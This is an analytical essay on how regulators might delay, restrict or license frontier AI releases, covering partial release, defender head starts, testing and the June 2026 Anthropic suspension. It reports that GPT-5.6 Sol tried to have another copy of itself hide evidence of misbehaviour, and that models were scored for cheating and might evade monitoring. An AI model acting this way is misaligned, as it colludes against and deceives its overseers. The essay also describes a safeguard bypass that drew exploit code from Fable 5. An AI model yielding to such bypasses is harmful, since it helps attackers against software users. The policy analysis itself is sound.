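The officials reportedly feared cyberattacks on critical public and military infrastructure, and misuse by forces under hostile governments. Neither Quartz nor TechSpot links the restriction to METR's time-horizon estimates.

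OpenAI considered Sol better at helping people find and fix flaws than at carrying out complete attacks. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some building blocks of an exploit but did not produce a complete working exploit by itself. OpenAI concluded that Sol was below its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It also acknowledged that benchmark thresholds cannot capture every way people might use a model, and gave this as one reason for stronger safeguards and a phased release.

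OpenAI complied with the government's request but wrote that such a process should not "become the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users, including cyber defenders and partners abroad. The company called the preview a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process under the June executive order.

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluated the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described a "collaborative back and forth" in which reviewers raised concerns for the company to resolve. The administration then approved a broad release, which began on 9 July.

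The preview lasted 13 days, about as long as maintainers take on average to patch one serious flaw, according to Anthropic. That gave the government time to test the model, but it cannot have given defenders much of a head start. OpenAI's objection is weaker against two weeks of testing than against a lasting system in which officials choose a company's customers.

### Releasing to a fifth of the users

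A regulator could also limit the number of people who use a model, without judging who is trustworthy. The economist Charles Manski shows in *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness* (2009) that minimax regret can favour this. He considers a planner who knows what a familiar treatment does but not whether a new one is better, and who may give the new treatment to any share of the population.

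Suppose the familiar treatment is withholding the model, which yields 0. Releasing it to everyone might yield a gain of 10 or a loss of 40, the best and worst results for release in the invented decision. If the regulator releases it to a share *s* of users:

- When the model is beneficial, the regret is the gain that excluded users miss, 10 × (1 − s).
- When the model is harmful, the regret is the loss that included users cause, 40 × s.

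A larger share lowers the first figure and raises the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal:

s = largest gain / (largest gain + largest loss) = 10 / (10 + 40) = 20%

The largest regret is then 8, compared with 10 for withholding the model and 40 for releasing it to everyone. Other rules don't lead to this compromise. *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty* (Manski, 2025) shows that a planner who maximises expected welfare would treat everybody or nobody, unless the two options were tied. In this example, a planner who followed maximin would withhold the model.

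The share can change as evidence arrives. If monitoring of the first users showed that the worst possible loss was 10, the regulator would raise the share to 50%. In Manski's example, a school district gives a new programme to 32.5% of pupils at first, then to 40%, 50%, 70% and finally all of them as their results come in. In *Adaptive Minimax-Regret Treatment Choice with Application to Drug Approval*, Manski extends the idea to medicines and suggests letting companies market a new drug to part of the population.

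Some people object that a lottery treats people in the same position differently. Manski replies that everyone has the same chance before the draw, as with jury service or random tax audits.

The harder problem for AI is that the formula assumes a fifth of the users will cause a fifth of the harm. That assumption is reasonable for a medicine whose side effects hurt only the people who take it. Manski warns that diversification may be impossible when one person's treatment affects others, and gives the example of carbon emissions, which change the global climate wherever they occur. AI-assisted attacks raise the same difficulty because they harm people other than the user.

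Suppose ten groups would misuse a dangerous model, and any one of them could cause the full loss of 40. If the regulator gives access to 20% of users at random, the chance that at least one of the ten gets it is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. The expected loss is then about 36 instead of 8. Under minimax regret, the best share would now be just under 3%, with a largest regret of 9.7, which is hardly better than withholding the model from everyone.

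Vetting users can work much better than choosing them by lottery. If vetted users could provide half of the possible benefit and would cause only 5% of the possible harm, the two regrets would be 5 and 2. People without access can also benefit. For example, a patch for Firefox protects everyone who installs it. The case for partial release of an AI model therefore depends on how good the vetting is, and the 20% figure offers little guidance.

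### Giving defenders the newer model first

Vetting can also determine who gets a model first. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) treats the timing of release as a game in which a developer decides how many weeks defenders will have a new model before attackers get it. The two sides then race over each software flaw. A defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, and users take another nine weeks to install it. An attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit, or work backwards from a shipped patch. Each side attempts one step a week, and its chance of completing that step depends on the model it uses.

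Nobody has measured these chances. The researchers had GPT-5.1 play five security experts and estimate them from benchmark results and other documents. With Mythos Preview, for example, an attacker has a 31% chance each week of finding a flaw and a 26% chance of turning it into an exploit. Dividing one by each chance gives the average wait for that step, and adding up the waits gives these totals for a single flaw:

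| Who has which model | Attacker's weeks to a working exploit | Defender's weeks to a shipped patch |
|---|---|---|
| Both have Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.7 | 13.2 |
| Both have Mythos Preview | 7.1 | 10.2 |
| Only the defender has Mythos Preview | 11.7 | 10.2 |

Giving both sides the better model speeds both up but widens the attacker's lead from 1.5 weeks to 3.1 weeks. If only the defender gets it, the defender finishes first on average.

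In the full game, defenders' welfare likewise depended on the gap between the two sides' models and hardly at all on how good the model was when both sides shared it. When both sides always had the same model, attack frequency rose from 0.27 with GPT-4o to 0.34 with Mythos Preview, but defenders' losses barely changed, from 13.8 to 13.2. One unit of loss is the damage from a week's attack on a completely unpatched flaw. Keeping attackers on Opus 4.6 while defenders had Mythos Preview reduced losses to 9.5 and attack frequency to 0.26.

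The best head start for Mythos Preview was 24 weeks when the two sides raced over two flaws. When the researchers randomly varied the estimated chances, some head start was better than none in 80% to 95% of the trials, depending on which pair of models they compared. The best length is much less certain because it depends on what each week of delay costs the developer. The researchers had no data on that cost, so they chose a value at which the decision was not trivial. Anthropic released Fable 5 nine weeks after it announced Mythos Preview, but with safeguards, which the game leaves out.

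The game also assumes that all defenders have the new model from the first day and that attackers cannot get anything equivalent until the developer releases it, and both assumptions favour giving defenders a head start.

### Whom a restriction delays

Commey's model allows attackers to find substitutes. Skilled attackers may steal a model, copy its abilities through a hosted service or wait for a foreign release. Defenders can look for substitutes too, but many small ones lack the means, and casual attackers have hardly any. If a group finds substitutes at a rate of λ per year, the chance that it still has none after *t* years is e^(−λt). Release gives new capability only to a group without a substitute, so:

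capability added by release = usefulness of the model × e^(−λt)

In Commey's baseline, skilled attackers take 1.05 years on average to find a substitute, and defenders take 1.43. If the model is worth 1 unit of capability to every group, releasing it raises expected capability after one year by 0.39 units for skilled attackers, 0.50 for defenders and nearly 1 for casual attackers. A restriction therefore holds back casual attackers most, but it also holds back defenders more than skilled attackers. It could still be worthwhile if casual attackers would do a lot of damage.

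A head start protects people only if the selected defenders put their protection in place before skilled attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy at a rate of μ per year and the window lasts τ years, the chance of success is:

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Commey's baseline has defenders deploying in about five months on average. The table applies the formula to windows of different lengths.

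| Window | Attackers take about a year to find a substitute | Attackers take three months |
|---|---|---|
| 13 days (the GPT-5.6 preview) | 8% | 8% |
| 9 weeks (Mythos Preview to Fable 5) | 33% | 26% |
| 24 weeks (the best window in *The Oracle's Gambit*) | 58% | 37% |
| No end date | 72% | 38% |

If attackers find substitutes quickly, a longer window soon stops helping, and only faster patching can raise defenders' chance of success much further. The rates are illustrative because nobody has measured how long attackers take to find substitutes or how long defenders take to patch.

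Commey then compares four policies: controlling access, giving defenders a head start before publishing the weights, publishing immediately with safeguards, and publishing immediately with few restrictions. At the baseline, the head start does slightly better than immediate publication with safeguards. Across 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs, immediate publication with safeguards is best in 44%, the head start in 31%, controlled access in 18%, and immediate publication with few restrictions in 7%.

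These shares depend on the ranges Commey chose and are not probabilities. Controlled access was best in 8% of combinations with narrower ranges and in 32% with wider ones. The comparison is more useful for showing which facts matter. Controlled access was best in 2.5% of combinations when casual misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 38% when it was in the highest. A regulator considering a restriction should therefore try to find out how many more people could do harm because of a public release.

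Neither study separately examines the arrangement Anthropic settled on, which gives the public a filtered version of the model and vetted users a less filtered one. If the filters hold, this arrangement could preserve most of the public benefit while keeping defenders ahead in hacking ability. If attackers get past the filters, it becomes much more like releasing the model to attackers and defenders at the same time.

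### Favouritism and concentrated power

Whoever chooses a powerful model's users also gives some companies an advantage over their rivals. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Government selection has the same problem. TechSpot found the administration's criteria for access to GPT-5.6 unclear. Quartz reports that OpenAI and the administration were also discussing a possible government stake in the company, which would mean officials were choosing the customers of a business the government partly owned.

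Published criteria help, and Anthropic lists the evidence it wants for each tier of its verification program. It also aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days. But Anthropic alone decides when to withdraw access, and a rejected applicant can only reapply to Anthropic. Toh and Jain propose that an independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, set the tiers and govern access to them. In its April announcement, Anthropic also suggested that an independent body might eventually be the best place for work like Project Glasswing.

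Developers also have commercial reasons to restrict access. Commey points out that controlled access protects subscription revenue and keeps customers dependent, whether or not it makes anyone safer. A developer may therefore restrict a model more than is good for society. It may also release a model too freely if doing so hurts a competitor and other people bear the harm. A regulator should not treat either choice as good evidence of how dangerous the model is.

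### Leaks and substitutes

Each new user is another possible source of a leak. Anthropic's June expansion raised the number of organisations with access from roughly 50 to roughly 200. If each had an independent 0.5% chance of letting an attacker into its account, the chance of at least one leak would rise from about 22% to about 63%. Outsiders can also try to copy a model's abilities by collecting its answers. TechSpot reports that Anthropic accused the Chinese company Alibaba of illegally extracting capabilities from Claude.

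The developer can close a stolen account once it notices the misuse, and tools that return only patches or alerts reduce the risk further. These measures make it safer to admit more defenders, but admitting more of them to protect more systems still gives attackers more ways to reach the model.

Open-weight models limit how long any restriction can work. Commey cites evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute, which found in July 2026 that the leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months in 2025. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within six to twelve months.

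Supporters of restriction can reply that not everyone who can download a model can run it. The developer of Kimi K3, an open-weight model released in July, recommends using at least 64 specialised chips to run it. A well-funded group could rent them, but many casual attackers could not. A few months' delay is also valuable if defenders use it to patch their systems. Commey therefore recommends tying a head start to milestones such as tested patches and protected systems, so that it does not end before the flaws are fixed.

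## Delaying release

A delay can give defenders time to patch their systems and regulators time to find out what a model can do. Waiting to learn more is worthwhile only if the findings could change the regulator's decision, and if the chance of that outweighs what people lose by going without the model.

### What a test is worth

The value of information is how much a test result would raise the expected value of a regulator's decision. In the invented decision, the moderate expert put the probabilities of low, middle and high capability at 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Given those probabilities, the best option was a conditional licence, with an expected value of 4.9.

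A perfect test would show which level was right. The regulator would release the model if capability was low, license it if capability was in the middle and withhold it if capability was high. Before the test, the expected value of deciding this way is:

0.7 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 + 0.1 × 0 = 7.8

The test is therefore worth 7.8 − 4.9 = 2.9.

A simpler test might show only whether capability is high. The regulator would withhold the model if capability was high and release it otherwise, for an expected value of 0.7 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 7.4. This test adds 2.5 to the expected value, most of what a perfect test would add. Avoiding the licence's loss in the high case accounts for 1.5 of that. The other 1.0 comes from releasing the model more freely when capability is not high, so developers also benefit from a good test.

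Real tests are sometimes wrong. Suppose a test flags 80% of highly capable models but also 10% of the others. If it flags a model, the chance that the model is highly capable is 47%, and the regulator should restrict access. If it doesn't, the chance is about 2%, and the regulator should allow the release. The expected value with the test is about 6.0, which is 1.1 more than without it.

Running the same tasks again may not help. For GPT-5.6 Sol, a rerun that didn't settle how to score cheating would probably produce estimates just as far apart, so the regulator would have the same probabilities and issue the same licence. A small change in the probabilities wouldn't alter that decision either. If the chance of the middle case stays at 20%, the licence is the best option whenever the chance of high capability is between about 4% and 21%, so a test is useful only if some possible result would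 move that chance outside the range.

### How long to wait

Suppose the model yields nothing while the regulator waits, and its benefits and harms otherwise build up evenly until a better model replaces it. Let V(now) be the expected value of the best decision today, V(test) the expected value with the test result, and *f* the share of the model's useful life that the wait uses up. Waiting is better if:

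(1 − f) × V(test) > V(now)

This is the same as:

V(test) − V(now) > f × V(test)

The left side of the rule is the value of information, and the right side is the loss from waiting. The table applies the rule to a model with a useful life of one year.

| Test | Value of information | Longest wait worth making |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect test | 2.9 | 4.5 months |
| Shows only whether capability is high | 2.5 | 4 months |
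| Flags 80% of highly capable models and 10% of others | 1.1 | 2 months |
| Rerun that leaves the scoring dispute open | 0 | None |

If a better model arrives after six months, each of these limits halves.

The limits also depend on whose probabilities the regulator uses. For the test that shows only whether capability is high, the optimist would wait just over a month and the pessimist nine months, so a regulator could impose a one-month delay for that test without deciding which expert was right. But for the test that is sometimes wrong, the optimist would wait only about ten days.

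Waiting loses less value if some people have the model in the meantime, as they did in the GPT-5.6 preview. A full year of restricted access has an expected value of 3.1 under the moderate expert's probabilities. With restricted access during the wait, it would be worth waiting up to seven months, instead of four, for the test that detects only high capability.

### Option value

A developer could object that the regulator can test the model while people use it. Whether that is good enough depends on what the regulator can undo.

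In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, analysed choices that are hard or impossible to reverse, such as building on unspoilt land. A planner who expects a dam to be slightly more valuable than the valley it would flood might build it at once. But if better information is coming, the planner has an extra reason to wait, because the dam can still be built next year but the valley can't be restored once it is flooded. Economists call the benefit of keeping such a choice open its option value, and even a planner who doesn't mind risk should take it into account.

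Suppose, in the invented decision, a one-month test will show whether the model's capability is high. The regulator can wait for the result, or license the model now and change the decision when the result arrives.

| Choice | Expected value over the year |
|---|---|
| Wait a month, then decide | 6.8 |
| License now, and stop all further harm by withdrawing the model if capability is high | 7.2 |
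| License now, with no way to prevent the harm if capability is high | 5.8 |

Licensing immediately is better if withdrawal works, because people get an extra month's use from the model, but otherwise waiting is better. With these figures, the regulator should wait if more than about 36% of the loss in the high case would happen despite a withdrawal after one month. The share is almost certainly higher than that for a model with published weights. It may be lower for a hosted model, unless attackers can do most of their damage in the first few weeks or steal the weights.

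### How long testing takes

According to METR, a time-horizon evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks. The roughly 1,000 attempts could in theory finish in about a day, but METR first has to set up access to the model and try it on a small set of practice tasks to choose suitable agent software. METR often has to restart attempts because the computer systems running them break down or a task turns out to be faulty. Staff then look for cheating and check that the limit on how much text the model could use was high enough.

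The 13-day GPT-5.6 preview was therefore long enough for about one such evaluation. A month might also leave time to fix any bugs that a model exploited and then rerun the affected tasks.

Building longer tasks takes much more time. METR warned on 8 May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and it published results from longer tasks on 20 November, more than six months later. This gap is only a rough guide to how long the work takes, because METR may have started on the tasks before May and may have had other work to do. But six months is longer than the moderate expert would wait even for a perfect test. Evaluators need to build hard tasks before models that require them arrive, and a regulator could pay for that work in advance.

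### The executive order of June 2026

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, gives the US government up to 30 days to review a model. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, reports that the May draft allowed up to 90 days and that some in the industry wanted 14. Trump was due to sign that draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, raised concerns. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, describes the draft as nearly identical to the signed order.

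The Federal Register text gave several agencies 60 days to set up the classified benchmarks and design the voluntary framework with developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development counts as a "covered frontier model". Rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property apply to the government's access. The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together.

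The order does not authorise mandatory licensing. Its other sections direct agencies to strengthen their own cyber defences, set up a clearinghouse with industry to find software flaws and distribute patches, and prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

The 30 days come before trusted partners receive the model. The order sets no minimum time between their access and public release, so a developer could take part fully and still give defenders only a few days' head start.

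The window is long enough for tests that already exist, and a standing set of classified benchmarks should let the government start quickly. But those benchmarks measure only cyber capabilities, so they would not settle a dispute about biological weapons or automated AI research. The order also gives the government no power to stop a release if the results are bad. The government has to persuade the developer, although Ropes & Gray, a law firm, warns that the voluntary arrangement could become an expectation that companies comply.

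Developers may not know in advance whether a model is covered, because the criteria are classified. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, a note by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues from the law firm Skadden, still suggests that developers consider allowing for the 30 days in their release plans and that customers prepare for possible delays.

The framework was due by 1 August, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). On 3 August, CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that the framework was complete and that the White House would discuss it with companies the next day. The official gave no details of its contents, and the White House had still not published it in September.

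That month the administration reached an agreement with the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, after a lawsuit under the Freedom of Information Act. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration then declined to produce key documents. Without them, outsiders cannot judge whether the government's tests can settle the disputes that would justify a delay. The government could publish how long each review took, what kinds of test it ran and whether the results changed the release, without revealing the benchmarks.

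### Amodei's waiting period

A regulator can also delay a developer's own use of a model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress so that work on preventing risks could keep up. His follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), outlined possible legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and audits, and evaluators inside AI companies with roughly the same access as employees. The legislation would also let the government block a model's training, internal use or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

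The plan would also make companies wait before using a significantly more capable frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones. Amodei suggests a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a qualified agency could extend substantially. The wait is meant to prevent AI models from building their successors in a rapid cycle that people neither take part in nor understand. Amodei still opposes a general pause, believing that authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, that the benefits of AI are large, and that companies can build it safely.

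Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of 14 days as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company also postponed pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic moved staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models.

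Critics who want a bigger slowdown say the proposed waits would achieve little. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which assumes that the waiting period applies to every improvement in a model.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
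|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days' wait | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days' wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These estimates are medians with wide uncertainty. By the same modelling, a single six-week delay to pre-training would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the group's model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait would delay it by 37. Because both sets of estimates come from the same group's modelling, their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

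Delaying release has a small effect on research progress because researchers continue to use the previous model during the wait, and it is only slightly worse. If the new model would make research 20% faster, researchers with the old one need 60 days for work that would otherwise take 50. A 60-day wait therefore sets them back ten days, although such losses add up over several generations of models.

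Lifland still considers the waiting period a step in the right direction and useful practice for longer ones. But he wants an immediate pause on AI research and development, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In this comparison, Häggström wants to stop the car, while Amodei proposes slowing from 90 to about 85 kilometres an hour.

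In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei that a federal law should leave states free to go further, but objects that Amodei mostly asserts rather than argues that careful work can make the risks very small. If it can't, a short delay only postpones the danger.

The proposed wait applies to a model with "significantly greater capabilities", so somebody has to decide which models qualify, which is difficult when the estimates are disputed. GPT-5.6 Sol would probably not have qualified at a time horizon of 11.3 hours but certainly would have at 270 hours. Applying the wait to every new frontier model would avoid the dispute, but it would slow minor improvements.

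### Economic models of gradual adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that might prove disastrous. In their model, each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may cause a disaster at an unknown date. If it does, some of the sectors using it will be unable to switch back, and the damage will be proportional to how capable the technology has become.

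In simplified form, a sector should switch when:

gain from switching now > μ × λ × η × L

Here μ is the current probability that the technology is the disastrous kind, and λ is the rate at which a disaster arrives if it is. η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back, and L is the lasting loss if it can't. As time passes without a disaster, μ falls and more sectors should switch. Adoption therefore starts slowly, with the least dangerous uses, and speeds up later under fairly weak conditions.

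A lack of bad news lowers μ only slowly. Suppose μ, the chance that the technology is disastrous, starts at 20%, and that a disaster would take two years on average to arrive if the technology is disastrous. After a month without a disaster, μ is still 19.3%. After a year it is 13%, and after four years it is 3%. A 30-day delay is therefore nearly useless if the regulator only watches for trouble, so the delay has to include tests.

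Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster improvement can be a reason for slower adoption, if the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's capabilities. Faster improvement makes a later disaster worse. It also moves more of the total benefit into the future, so a short delay sacrifices relatively little. Companies that bear only part of the damage will adopt the technology too quickly. If regulators cannot set a separate tax for each sector, they can still do some good by banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until a disaster seems unlikely enough.

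The model assumes that society learns about the danger at the same rate however many sectors use the technology. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) instead allows people to learn both by waiting and by using the technology more widely. Wider use can reveal harms but may be impossible to reverse, while waiting postpones the benefits. The paper shows that an adaptive speed limit gives the best guarantee against the worst case. Under this policy, the regulator caps how far the technology can spread in each period and adjusts the cap as evidence arrives. If the number of possible levels of use is finite, it is also the only policy with this guarantee that a regulator would never have reason to abandon halfway.

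A regulator might cap the number of users of a hosted AI model and raise the cap after each satisfactory round of tests. This would waste less time than a fixed release date, which keeps everyone waiting even if the tests finish early.

### What waiting can cost

Rivals may catch up during a delay. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, cites the AI Futures Project's estimate that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, and that the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. Gan treats that year as the longest delay a regulator can accept, and asks whether it is long enough to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling.

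Whether a 12-month delay is long enough depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. In Gan's main scenario, researchers must halve the danger almost six times to get below the ceiling. That takes about 17 months if the laboratory devotes all its computing power to safety. The laboratory has 30 months, counting 18 months of development at full speed and the 12 months of delay. If safety research were half as productive, the work would take 34 months, and no policy could satisfy both the ceiling and the deadline. These figures rest on the forecasters' judgements, but they show why a long delay needs a plan for using the time.

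The argument about rivals is stronger against stopping development than against delaying a release. A company that holds back a finished model for 30 days loses sales, but its researchers can keep working on the next one. If only one company waits, its domestic competitors can take its customers, so developers have good reason to prefer a rule that applies to all of them.

Defenders also lose time, because under the June order the government's 30 days can pass before any trusted partner gets the model. The leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks in July 2026, so a full 30-day review could use up between a seventh and a quarter of the time before attackers can download something similar. The government could avoid most of this loss by giving a few defenders access on the first day of its review.

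Some harms appear only when people use a model. METR learned about some of GPT-5.6 Sol's worst behaviour from incidents OpenAI had shared, including attempts to tell another copy of the model to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR credits OpenAI's extensive monitoring of the model's internal use with revealing relevant incidents. It thinks a traditional evaluation before release cannot show whether future models are just getting better at evading such monitoring, because evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems. A longer delay would not help them unless the developer also gave them that access.

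## Licensing with conditions

If delaying a model's release cannot reveal its harms, a regulator can allow the release under a conditional licence and keep some control over what happens afterwards. In the hypothetical decision, licensing still resulted in a loss of 15 if capability was high, and the size of that loss depends on the conditions.

### The parts of a licence

A workable licence has to settle five things:

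- What the developer may do. The licence might allow hosted access for the public but forbid publishing the weights. Because a developer can alter a hosted model every week, it also has to specify which changes need a new licence.
- What the developer must do in return. It might have to maintain certain safeguards, report misuse and finish further tests by a set date.
- Who has to prove what. A developer can reasonably have to show that its safeguards work, because testers can attack a filter and count how often they get through. Showing that a model lacks a dangerous ability is much harder. After release, the regulator could have to prove a breach before withdrawing the licence, except in a short emergency suspension.
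- When the licence ends. A European conditional drug authorisation lapses after a year unless the company renews it. Frontier models become outdated faster, so a licence might last three to six months.
- What happens after a breach. If a shutdown is the only penalty, it is too severe for a small breach. The regulator could first set a deadline for repairs, then limit the number of users or block certain kinds of request, and suspend the model only if those steps fail.

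### Conditions that work without a capability estimate

If the regulator licensed a model assuming its time horizon was 11 hours, and the true figure was 270 hours, some license conditions would still limit the harm.

| Condition | Effect if the model is far more capable than expected |
|---|---|
| The weights stay on the developer's computers | The developer can still switch the model off |
| Only a set number of people may use it | Fewer people can do harm, but each can do more |
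| The developer keeps records and reports misuse | Investigators can still trace an attack |
| Filters block dangerous requests | They still block most of them, but each failure does more damage |
| Extra safeguards apply above a measured horizon of 40 hours | The safeguards never apply |
| The developer retests when a score doubles | Nothing happens if the score is already at the test's ceiling |

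Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that an attacker who gets slightly past them reaches only low-risk material. This margin is a guard band for requests, and as with measurements, a wider one causes more false alarms.

Conditions tied to a score can still be worthwhile if the test is good. Suppose the licence's conditions apply only when a test flags the model, and the developer otherwise releases it freely. If the test flags a share *d* of highly capable models and 10% of the others, the expected value under the moderate expert's probabilities is:

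3.3 + 2.5 × *d*

A test that catches 80% of highly capable models gives 5.3, compared with 4.9 for applying the conditions to every model. If the test catches fewer than 64%, the regulator does better by applying them to every model. Whether GPT-5.6 Sol met a 40-hour trigger would have depended on how METR scored cheating, so nobody could have been confident that the test was good enough.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

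Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way past the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, the public version of Claude Mythos 5. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code that showed how to exploit one of them.

On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5's public release, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*, citing Bloomberg, reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company not to give foreign nationals anywhere access to either model without a licence. According to Fortune (2026), the order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

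The government and Anthropic gave different accounts of the danger. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) relates the government's account, as told by the former AI czar David Sacks. Sacks said that a trusted partner had demonstrated a bypass that could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic refused when the administration asked it to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a narrow technique that was essentially asking the model to read code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that the flaws in the demonstration it reviewed were minor and already known.

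Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* describes intense daily talks over the next two weeks. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed a list of organisations to use Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the department had evaluated "diversion risks". In export control, diversion means that a product reaches people who are not allowed to have it.

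Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic undertook to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick said the department could restore the restrictions if Anthropic broke its commitments or if circumstances changed.

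Anthropic also promised the government expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, including a chance to test the models' safeguards before broad release. It offered staff and computing power for joint research.

### What the evidence showed

Anthropic itself described the underlying model as better at hacking than any other. The dispute was about how much of that ability the Amazon technique made accessible.

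Anthropic tested whether the technique exposed an ability unique to Mythos-class models by giving other models the same tasks. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws, and every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such ability, but the company had a commercial interest in that answer. Such a comparison is useful when estimates of a model's absolute capability differ widely, because it measures marginal risk directly. But the tasks may have been easy if every model could do them, so a regulator would also want to know what the technique did on hard targets.

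Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but flags harmless coding requests more often. Even at that rate, if each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic says the few answers that get through may lack the detail an attacker needs. Even so, a licence should require the developer to detect users who keep trying.

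Anthropic says researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the department's own testers thought highly of safeguards that the department had treated as inadequate.

Nobody had an agreed scale for judging how serious a bypass was. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, based on four criteria:

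- how far the bypass takes a user beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily people can find it

On Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low for added capability but might score high for ease, because it took little more than a request to fix code. The June outline did not include a rule for combining the scores, so two regulators could use it and still disagree.

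A short suspension while officials checked a serious warning could have been reasonable, because a hosted model is easy to switch off and on. But 18 days is a long time for such a check, and nationality was a poor basis for deciding who kept access. As written, the order would have let an American criminal use Fable 5 while barring a Canadian hospital. Fable 5 already passed hacking questions to the weaker Opus 4.8, so a narrower order could have required Anthropic to pass on more of them during the investigation. If Sacks is right that Anthropic refused to make a repair, a licence with graduated penalties would have given the government a way to insist on one.

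### A licence without published criteria

After 30 June, Anthropic had something like a conditional licence with several parts missing.

| Part of a licence | Reported terms |
|---|---|
| Permission | Anthropic may provide both models without an export licence |
| Conditions | Deal with security risks, cooperate on protocols, report malicious activity |
| Standard of proof | None published |
| Expiry | None reported |
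| Breach | Commerce may restore the restrictions |

Frazier (2026), in *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*, judges the original order by four principles: the rules should be public, people should know them before they act, officials should have clear authority, and officials should treat like cases alike. Frazier finds problems with the order on all four. The public learned of the order from Anthropic, hardly anyone had expected export controls on access to a model, and the legal authority was doubtful. Other developers also had models with advanced cyber capabilities, but Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to restrict them in the same way.

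Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes speculation that the government was targeting Anthropic, which the Pentagon had designated a supply chain risk in February. That speculation would have been easier to test if the government had published its criteria.

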